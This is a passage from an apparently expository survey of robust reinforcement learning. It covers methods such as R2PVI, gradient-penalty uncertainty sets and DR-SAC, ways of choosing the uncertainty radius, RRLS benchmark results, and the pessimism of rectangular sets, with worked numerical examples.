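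With either set, returns fell more slowly than with plain PPO as the changes grew. Without any change, double sampling had slightly lower returns than PPO, while the feature-based penalty sometimes had higher ones, which the paper attributes to regularisation of the network's parameters. The penalty subtracts the same amount from every target in a batch, so its effect under changed conditions may also come from training rather than from accounting for a worst case.

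They then trained policies to steer a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, to a target up to two metres away. Steering commands ranged from −2 to 2. During testing, they added noise between 1 and 1.5 to every command, so the robot constantly pulled to one side.

| Training method | Reached the target after noisy training | Reached the target after noise-free training |
|---|---|---|
| Robust PPO (double sampling or feature-based set) | 100% | 100% |
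| Random noise added to actions | 67.5% | 13% |
| Random simulator parameters | 9% | 2% |
| Plain PPO | 0% | 0% |

The robust method is double sampling in the second column and the feature-based set in the third. A navigation task with two state variables and one action is much simpler than walking, but the comparison includes the randomisation methods that engineers would otherwise use.

### Linear structure with a divergence penalty

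The method of Tang and colleagues, called R2PVI, avoids the projection problem by assuming a structure that keeps Q-functions exactly linear. Every nominal next-state distribution must be a mixture of d unknown factor distributions,

P0(s'|s,a) = Σ φ_i(s,a)·μ_i(s'),

where the known features φ_i(s,a) are non-negative and sum to 1. The adversary may change each factor but not the mixture weights, and it pays λ times the divergence of each factor in proportion to that factor's weight. Rewards are also linear in the features, and the process lasts a fixed number of steps H.

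Because the total is a weighted sum over factors, the adversary can solve a separate problem for each factor. Let m_i be the penalised worst-case value for factor i. The worst-case value at any state-action pair (s,a) is then Σ φ_i(s,a)·m_i, so the learner needs only d numbers per step, one per factor, even with infinitely many states.

The learner can't sample from a factor directly, but it can estimate means under the factors by regression. The nominal mean of any function h(s') is Σ φ_i(s,a)·E_i[h], where E_i is the mean under factor i, so regressing h(s') on the features estimates every E_i[h] at once. For a KL penalty, h is exp(−V/λ) and m_i = −λ·log E_i[h]. Noise can make an estimate of E_i[h] negative, so a program has to keep the estimates above zero before taking logarithms.

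The structure also makes the adversary weaker. Suppose one factor has the next-state distribution of the running example and another leads to the states worth 10 and 6 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. At λ = 10.81, their penalised worst cases are 6.91 and 8.22. For an action that mixes the factors in proportions 0.7 and 0.3, the structured worst case is 7.30, while an adversary that can change the mixed distribution freely can lower the value to 7.28. The difference is small here, but structure can also rule out unrealistic combinations of changes, since changing a factor affects every pair that uses it.

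Earlier methods with the same structure limit the divergence instead of penalising it, so they need a numerical search for each of the d factors at each of the H steps. With KL and total variation penalties, Tang and colleagues found that R2PVI took about as long as non-robust algorithms for linear problems. They tested it on a simulated linear MDP and an American put option, without neural networks. The bounds cover the linear algorithm, provided the environment is such a mixture.

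### Two reasons for caution with offline data

R2PVI learns from a fixed dataset, so its value estimates include a deduction for missing data, usually called pessimism, in addition to the robustness penalty. The robustness penalty protects against differences between the simulator and the real environment, while pessimism protects against errors in estimating the simulator from limited data.

In the bound that Tang and colleagues prove, the uncertainty at a state-action pair is proportional to

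Σ over i of ‖φ_i(s,a)·1_i‖ measured with Λ⁻¹,

where 1_i is the vector with a one in position i and zeros elsewhere, and Λ is a matrix that records how much data the learner has in each feature direction. If every state-action pair has its own feature, the term is about 1/√n at a pair with n observations. It is 0.2 after 25 observations and 0.02 after 2,500.

The robustness penalty doesn't shrink as the learner gets more data. With a KL penalty at λ = 10.81, the running example still loses 0.49 of its nominal mean. The two deductions can also favour different actions. An action with a deterministic outcome has no robustness penalty, but its pessimism term is large if the dataset contains only one example of it. A gamble that appears thousands of times has almost no pessimism term but keeps its full robustness penalty.

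Robustness also increases the range of data the learner needs. The bound adds up the uncertainty along the trajectory of the best robust policy, under the least favourable transitions in a set determined by λ. Suppose a robot stays on a narrow path under the nominal kernel, but a plausible disturbance pushes it onto the grass. Data from the path may be enough for ordinary offline learning, but a robust learner also needs data from the grass. Tang and colleagues prove a lower bound with the same kind of term, so a better algorithm can't remove this requirement.

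Robust fitted Q-iteration has no explicit pessimism term. Its theorem instead assumes that the dataset covers the state-action pairs any policy would visit under the nominal kernel, and its implementation keeps the policy close to the actions in the data.

### Penalising sensitivity to simulator parameters

Engineers often express doubts about a simulator in terms of its parameters, such as friction or mass. *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization* (Zhang, Wang and Boedecker, 2022) therefore lets the adversary change a parameter vector w by at most α. If α is small, the expected next value E0[V] is approximately linear in w over this range, so the adversary can lower it by at most about α times the length of its gradient with respect to w. This gradient, and therefore the penalty, is large for a policy that relies on an exact friction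 coefficient.

Their formula differs from this in one respect. It computes a gradient length for each next state separately and adds up the lengths:

α · ∫ ‖∇_w P(s'|s,a;w)·V(s')‖ ds'.

This lets the adversary choose a different parameter change for every next state, so the penalty is at least as large as the one above and can be much larger. Suppose the next state is drawn from a Gaussian with mean w and standard deviation 1, and every state is worth 10. Changing w does not affect the expected value, but the formula still gives a penalty of about 8α. Adding a constant to all values also changes the penalty, as it did for the first tabular penalties.

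The convergence theorem requires γ plus α times the integral of ‖∇_w P‖ to be at most 1. In the Gaussian example with γ = 0.99, this limits α to about 0.013, just over 1 per cent of the noise's standard deviation. The theorem applies to evaluating a fixed policy with a known transition density.

Most simulators don't supply such a density, so the program builds a local one. It treats each observed next state as the mean of a small Gaussian and lets the adversary change that Gaussian's parameters. The policy must then tolerate small shifts in the next state, much as with a Wasserstein set. This works even when the simulator is deterministic. If the value drops by 20 per metre near an edge, allowing a shift of one centimetre lowers it by about 0.2.

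Zhang, Wang and Boedecker also adapt the shape of the uncertainty set, making it wider along the parameters that affect the value most. In a test with friction in two directions, where the value's sensitivity to them was in the ratio 0.8 to 0.6, the set became an ellipse with half-axes 0.8α and 0.6α. This ellipse lies inside the original circle of radius α, so the adversary is weaker at the same α.

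They added the penalty to SAC, another actor-critic algorithm, and tested the policies by varying one physical parameter at a time over a range of values. The table gives the average return over that range for some of the tests.

| Task and changed parameter | Plain SAC | Circular set | Adapted set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole swing-up, pole mass | 155 | 160 | 193 |
| Walker standing, joint damping | 607 | 528 | 515 |
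| Four-legged robot walking, contact friction | 684 | 768 | 970 |
| Four-legged robot walking, joint damping | 676 | 658 | 785 |

The adapted set had the best average rank on all three tasks, although it did worse than plain SAC on the walker's joint damping, where results varied widely between runs. Some of the gains may come from regularisation in general, since a penalty on the size of the network's weights, with no adversary, reached 907 on the four-legged robot with changed friction.

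They also transferred policies from a simulator to a physical four-legged robot, a Unitree A1, with 50 trials per method. The policy with the adapted set stood up as well as it had in simulation, while the plain SAC policy failed to stand up. In the walking task, the plain policy hardly moved the robot's legs. The robust policy moved all four and travelled faster, but still did much worse than in simulation.

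### KL sets in continuous control

A KL set with a radius is harder to combine with a fixed dataset than a total variation set, because the logarithm in its dual form biases an estimate from one observed next state, even if λ is correct. In *DR-SAC*, Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2025) address this by training a generative network on the dataset and drawing several artificial next states from it for each state-action pair. They fit λ as a function of state and action, as robust fitted Q-iteration does with its cap, and build the resulting worst case into SAC.

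The convergence proof assumes exact updates and finitely many actions. It doesn't cover continuous actions, generated next states or a fitted λ. The plug-in estimate is also still too high on average when there are few generated states.

On five continuous control tasks, the reported returns under perturbations are, in the best case, 9.8 times those of SAC, and the reported training times are more than 80 per cent shorter than for robust fitted Q-iteration. The generative network also affects what the adversary can do. In a deterministic environment, a perfect network would return the same next state every time, so the KL set would contain only the nominal kernel. Any robustness then has to come from noise in the network's predictions, and the radius δ doesn't control the size of that noise.

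The theory for large state spaces is therefore well behind the programs that researchers run.

| Method | What the theorem covers | What the main experiments used |
|---|---|---|
| Robust fitted Q-iteration | Full minimisation over finite classes of functions, with broad data coverage | Gradient steps on neural networks, with restricted actions |
| Double sampling | Linear features, δ below 0.005 at γ = 0.99 | PPO networks with δ = 1/6 |
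| Feature-based set | Linear features and a small δ | PPO networks |
| R2PVI | Linear mixtures and a fixed number of steps | The linear algorithm |
| Gradient penalty | A fixed policy, a known transition density and a small α | SAC networks with local Gaussian models |
| DR-SAC | Exact updates with finitely many actions | SAC networks with generated next states |

The experiments don't establish which method is best, because the methods build on different learning algorithms, and the choice of algorithm can matter more than the robust update. On the unchanged Half-Cheetah, Zhou, Liu and colleagues report returns above 14,000 for plain SAC and below 3,000 for all their PPO versions, robust or not. A user who switched from SAC to robust PPO would lose most of the return on the nominal model, so it is more useful to compare a strong algorithm with and without a robust target.

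## Setting the radius and checking the learned policy

So far, the user has supplied the radius. It is hard to choose because samples from the nominal simulator contain no information about how far the simulator is from the real system.

### Sampling error and model error

A radius can cover two errors. Sampling error is the difference between the observed frequencies and the kernel that produced them, and it shrinks with more samples. Model error is the difference between the simulator's kernel and the real one, and more samples do not reduce it. *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) separates the two cases. If the data come from the system on which the policy will run, a radius of order √(log(1/p)/N) is enough for N transitions and confidence 1−p. If the radius must cover a change of season or a sim-to-real gap, N does not determine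 it.

For total variation, a standard concentration inequality gives the sampling radius. With k possible next states it is

√( log((2^k − 2)/p) / (2N) ).

Suppose a user applies this formula to simulator draws in the running example, where the values 10, 6 and 0 have nominal probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The real system's probabilities are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, so the model error is 0.1 and the real mean is 6.4. The table uses p = 0.05 and assumes that the observed frequencies equal the nominal probabilities.

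| Simulator draws | Sampling radius | Computed worst case | Real mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.049 | 6.91 | 6.40 |
| 100,000 | 0.0049 | 7.35 | 6.40 |
| 10 million | 0.0005 | 7.40 | 6.40 |

The policy looks safer as simulator draws accumulate, although the real system has not changed. A radius that is too large makes the policy too cautious. For example, a user with 100,000 transitions from the real system who keeps a radius of 0.1 subtracts 1.0 from the mean next value, when subtracting 0.05 would cover the sampling error.

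If both sampling error and model error matter, the user can add their radii for total variation, which obeys the triangle inequality, but not for KL divergence, which doesn't. If the draws miss a rare transition, a KL set centred on the observed frequencies also excludes the true kernel at every radius, so it can't cover the sampling error. With a generative model, the simplest solution is to draw samples until the sampling error is small and use the radius only for model error.

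### Using data from the real system

Suppose the simulator gives a robot a 0.10 probability of falling, and the real robot falls in 30 of 200 trials. The observed rate is 0.15, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.10 to 0.20, so a cautious user would choose a total variation radius of 0.10. If the rate stays the same over 20,000 trials, the upper end of the interval falls to 0.155 and the radius to 0.055. With more trials, the radius approaches the simulator's error of 0.05. It would shrink to zero only if the user centred the set on the real frequencies. The trials measure only the probability of falling, and the distance between the full next-state distributions may be larger.

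Real data are rarely plentiful at every state-action pair. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) suggests adjusting the radius to the number of observations of each transition, so the uncertainty sets are wide where data are scarce. *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces* (2026) instead places the uncertainty in the distribution of a random disturbance, such as demand or wind, so each observation of the disturbance gives information about transitions at many pairs. The paper proves finite-sample and asymptotic performance guarantees under conditions on the distance that defines the uncertainty set.

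### Using ranges of physical parameters

Engineers can often give a plausible range for a parameter even without real transitions. The range is easy to convert into a radius when the parameter is a slip probability. If a slip always leads to the same states in the same proportions, changing its probability from 0.1 to 0.2 moves the kernel by at most 0.1 in total variation. *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (2026) tests a planner this way, giving it a wrong slip probability and a radius large enough for the set to contain the true model. The experimenters know the true probability, but a user has to take the largest plausible one. The paper's set also excludes next states that the nominal model rules out, so it would not protect against slips if the nominal slip probability were zero.

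KL radii are harder to set. Li and colleagues point out that the same absolute change in a Poisson demand rate can produce KL divergences that differ by orders of magnitude. For a change from rate b to rate a, the divergence is a·log(a/b) − a + b. This divergence is 0.39 when average demand rises from 1 to 2 units, but 0.005 when demand rises from 100 to 101. A user who knows the simulator's rate can calculate the radius for one product, but the same radius won't suit a warehouse with many products.

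The resulting set also contains much more than the intended change. At a rate of 1, the probability of demand for six or more units is 0.0006. Doubling the rate raises it to 0.017, but a KL adversary with a radius of 0.39 can raise it to 0.09.

Li and colleagues avoid the conversion by building the set from several simulator settings, such as low, normal and peak demand. In each state, the adversary picks one mixture of the corresponding kernels and must use it for every action. The set is large only if the settings lead to different transitions. Their method finds a policy within ε of optimal, up to the error from approximating the value function, with on the order of 1/ε² samples, even in continuous state spaces. However, it needs samples from every setting, so a user who can sample only the nominal kernel can't use it.

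### Sweeping the radius

When neither real data nor parameter ranges determine the radius, the user can solve the problem at several radii and compare the policies. This takes no new draws if the program has stored the observed frequencies. Each solution is a good starting table for the next.

The policy often changes at only a few radii. One example is the earlier choice between the running example's risky action and a safe action that leads to the state worth 6. Under total variation, with the value table held fixed, the worst-case value is 7.4 − 10σ for the risky action (up to σ = 0.5) and 6 − 6σ for the safe one. These are equal at σ = 0.35, so the user only has to judge whether the model error could exceed 0.35.

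The sweep should also record how much robustness lowers the nominal mean and raises the worst case. Choosing the safe action lowers the nominal mean by 1.4. It raises the worst case by only 0.2 at σ = 0.4, and by at most 0.6 at any radius. A user might reasonably prefer the risky action even if a model error of 0.4 is possible.

Wang and colleagues tested a range of values for EWoK's tilt parameter λ on the simulated walker. They warn that setting λ too low can make policies too conservative and that the best value depends on the environment. A user who picks the radius by its score in altered simulators should hold out some simulator parameter values for the final test, or the reported score will be too high.

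### Raising the radius during training

A neural network may fail to learn anything useful against a strong adversary from the start. Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, therefore adjust a KL radius δ during training and steer it towards a target. After each round, the radius changes by

δ ← δ − c·[ γλ̄/(1−γ) − 2w·(δ_target − δ) ],

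where c is a step size, w sets the pull towards the target and λ̄ is the average dual variable. The dual variable measures how fast the worst case falls as the radius grows. In the running example it is 10.81 at δ = 0.05, so raising δ by 0.001 lowers the worst-case mean by about 0.011. The radius therefore grows more slowly when extra robustness would cost the learner more.

They added this schedule to three standard algorithms and trained each policy for a million steps on four simulated robots, with five random seeds. They then tested the policies with sensor noise, random actions or changes to the physical parameters. They report returns 24.1 per cent higher on average than those of the non-robust, fixed-radius and other scheduled versions. The table gives some of the returns when each physical parameter changes by up to the stated percentage.

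| Task, algorithm and change | Non-robust | Fixed radius | Random radius | Self-paced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, PPO, 10% | 1,625 | 477 | 642 | 2,015 |
| Walker, PPO, 50% | 611 | 293 | 368 | 636 |
| Hopper, PPO, 10% | 1,083 | 529 | 540 | 1,280 |
| Hopper, DDPG, 10% | 675 | 815 | 1,217 | 993 |
| Hopper, DDPG, 50% | 353 | 415 | 629 | 555 |

The target radius and the fixed radius were both 1, which lets a KL adversary raise a probability of 0.10 to about 0.69. The poor scores with a fixed radius may therefore show only that 1 is too large. The self-paced radius generally ends below the target, because the update stops when δ_target − δ equals γλ̄/(2w(1−γ)). A fairer comparison would fix the radius from the start at the value where the schedule ends.

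It is also unclear why the method works. These simulators are deterministic in their standard form, so the radius of an exact KL set would have no effect. The gains may come from how the networks approximate the dual.

Value iteration on a table doesn't need such a schedule, because it reaches the same solution from any starting table.

### Testing in altered simulators

A robust value is a computed guarantee, and it can be wrong if the uncertainty set omits the real dynamics or the code has a bug. The most direct check is to freeze the policy and run it in simulators with different physics. *RRLS* standardises this check for six simulated robots. For each robot, it varies one, two or three parameters, such as friction and body mass, over an evenly spaced grid and keeps them constant during each run. The lowest score on the grid measures worst-case performance, and the mean score measures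 average performance.

The mesh needn't include the nominal simulator. In the Hopper tests with two or three parameters, the torso mass ranges from 0.1 to 3.0, which excludes the reference value of 3.53. A user who wants to know how much robustness lowers nominal performance should test the nominal simulator separately.

The *RRLS* experiments used the three-parameter tests on five of the robots. Every method used TD3 as its base algorithm and trained for five million steps with ten random seeds. The scores below are averages over the robots, scaled so that non-robust TD3 scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1.

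| Method | What changes during training | Worst-case score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Domain randomisation | Random parameters in each episode | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| M2TD3 | An adversary picks the parameters | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RARL | An adversary pushes the robot | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| NR-MDP | An adversary disturbs the actions | −0.58 | −0.58 |

Domain randomisation had by far the best average score and the second-best worst-case score, although it doesn't optimise the worst case. It beat RARL's worst-case score on three of the five robots. The results varied widely between seeds. The worst-case scores of domain randomisation and M2TD3 each had a spread of about 1, so their ranking is uncertain.

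All the robust methods in the table train in altered conditions. *RRLS* did not test methods that use only nominal samples, which it describes as mathematically better founded but weaker in performance. The evidence for those methods comes mainly from their own papers, such as the Cartpole comparison in which EWoK beat domain randomisation. In that comparison, a single EWoK policy was tested on every change, while domain randomisation trained a separate policy for each parameter. If the user can vary the simulator's parameters, domain randomisation is still worth comparing, using the same number of simulator calls.

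Another useful comparison is a non-robust policy with a smaller discount factor. Using a contamination set has exactly the same effect as lowering the discount factor, and so does using a total variation set in a deterministic simulator. A robust method that can't beat this policy has therefore added only a shorter planning horizon.

Newer suites test more kinds of change. According to the survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), *Robust Gymnasium* (2025) covers disturbances to observations, actions, rewards and dynamics, but both it and *RRLS* still have few users. *RobustRLlib* (2026) adds a library of online, offline and safe learning methods and tests changes singly and in combination. Some of these tests include changes that an uncertainty set for transitions gives no guarantee against, such as a faulty sensor, so a bad score under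 sensor noise is not evidence that the radius was too small.

### Checking the calculation

To check whether the program solved the robust problem correctly, the user needs an instance small enough to solve exactly, such as the cliff grid on which Wang and colleagues tested EWoK. Tests in altered simulators can't show this.

The running example can be a first test of the inner minimisation. The program should reproduce the worst-case values found earlier, such as 6.37 for KL with δ = 0.05. At radius zero it should return the nominal mean, and the result should never rise as the radius grows.

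To test a whole run on a small MDP, the user can build the worst kernel from the final value table and run non-robust policy evaluation under it. The result should equal the robust value. If it is lower, the program has overestimated the worst-case value, perhaps because its surrogate operator is too optimistic.

The last check is to repeat the run with more draws. If independent runs agree with each other but not with the exact solution, the remaining error comes from the surrogate or from plug-in bias.

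### Symptoms and likely causes

| Symptom | Likely causes | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Robust values equal nominal ones | Deterministic simulator with a KL or chi-square set; plug-in target from one draw; λ too large | Count the distinct next states at each pair; add noise or change the set |
| Values collapse towards the minimum | Adversary can reach the worst state in the whole problem; KL radius near or above log(1/p_min) | Take V_min over physically possible next states; reduce the radius |
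| Values fall but the policy never changes | Norm penalty with equal radii; radius too small to change the best action | Forbid impossible transitions; sweep the radius |
| The iteration doesn't converge | Variance penalty with γ(1+√(2δ)) of 1 or more; negative probabilities in a norm penalty; function fitting | Run the exact dual form on a small table |
| Results change with batch size | Plug-in bias; missed rare transitions | Use larger batches or learn the dual variable from earlier draws |
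| Good worst-case scores, poor nominal ones | Radius too large; set contains impossible combinations | Sweep the radius; build the set from several simulator settings |

Some of these symptoms can occur in a correct run. Under total variation, for example, a radius well above 1−γ should narrow the range of values. *Qualitative Analysis of ω-Regular Objectives on Robust MDPs* (2025) explains that the adversary in any norm ball can always reach any group of states with positive probability in one step, unless the uncertainty set forbids transitions that are impossible under the nominal kernel. A variance penalty that violates the condition in the table may also still converge, as it did in Wang and Zhang's inventory tests.

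### Are rectangular sets too pessimistic?

For a rectangular set and a stationary policy, the robust value is the same whether the adversary chooses afresh at every step or commits to one kernel, because a single fixed kernel can achieve the worst case. This addresses a common objection to robust value iteration, that its adversary can change its choice at every step whereas a real robot has one mass and one coefficient of friction. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* notes that in the original problem the decision maker may change rules over time, but the adversary has to commit to one kernel.

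The pessimism comes from letting the adversary choose the distribution at each state-action pair independently. In the corridor used earlier to show NP-hardness, the process passes one gate with probability θ and another with probability 1−θ. If θ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the probability of passing both is at least 0.6·0.4 = 0.24. A rectangular adversary can set the probability of passing each gate to 0.4, which gives 0.16. The nominal probability of passing both is 0.25, at θ = 0.5, so the computed loss is 0.09 even though the real loss can't exceed 0.01.

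Independent choices are realistic for some systems. Li and colleagues give the example of a drone in wind whose distribution changes unpredictably during the flight. An adversary limited to one fixed wind distribution would be too weak in that case.

In *RRLS* tests with fixed parameters, M2TD3 had the best worst-case score and also beat TD3 on average. It did so even though it is based on robust value iteration, which may not find the best policy against a fixed worst simulator when the parameter ranges are not rectangular, as in *RRLS*. RARL improved the worst case but did worse than TD3 on average.

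Dropping rectangularity altogether would mean giving up value iteration. Li and colleagues cite a result that an equivalent problem with an s-rectangular set exists whenever the one-step recursion gives the correct robust value for every policy. Their own set reduces pessimism within each state by using the same mixture for all actions, but the adversary can still choose separately in each state, so this set wouldn't help in the corridor.

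*Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) studies an adversary with one budget for the whole kernel. It argues that the NP-hardness proof needs very large uncertainty sets, and that with a small budget the problem is more like a knapsack problem with a small capacity, which is much easier to solve. The comparison is informal, but it suggests that the hardness result may not apply to the sets people use in practice.

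A user can also keep the rectangular set for training and measure how pessimistic it is afterwards. If the set contains every plausible simulator, the robust value is a lower bound on the policy's worst performance among them. The lowest score in tests with fixed parameters is an upper bound, apart from random error in the scores. In the corridor, the bounds are 0.16 and 0.24. When they are far apart, testing more parameter values can lower the upper bound, and using a set with fewer impossible combinations can raise the lower bound.
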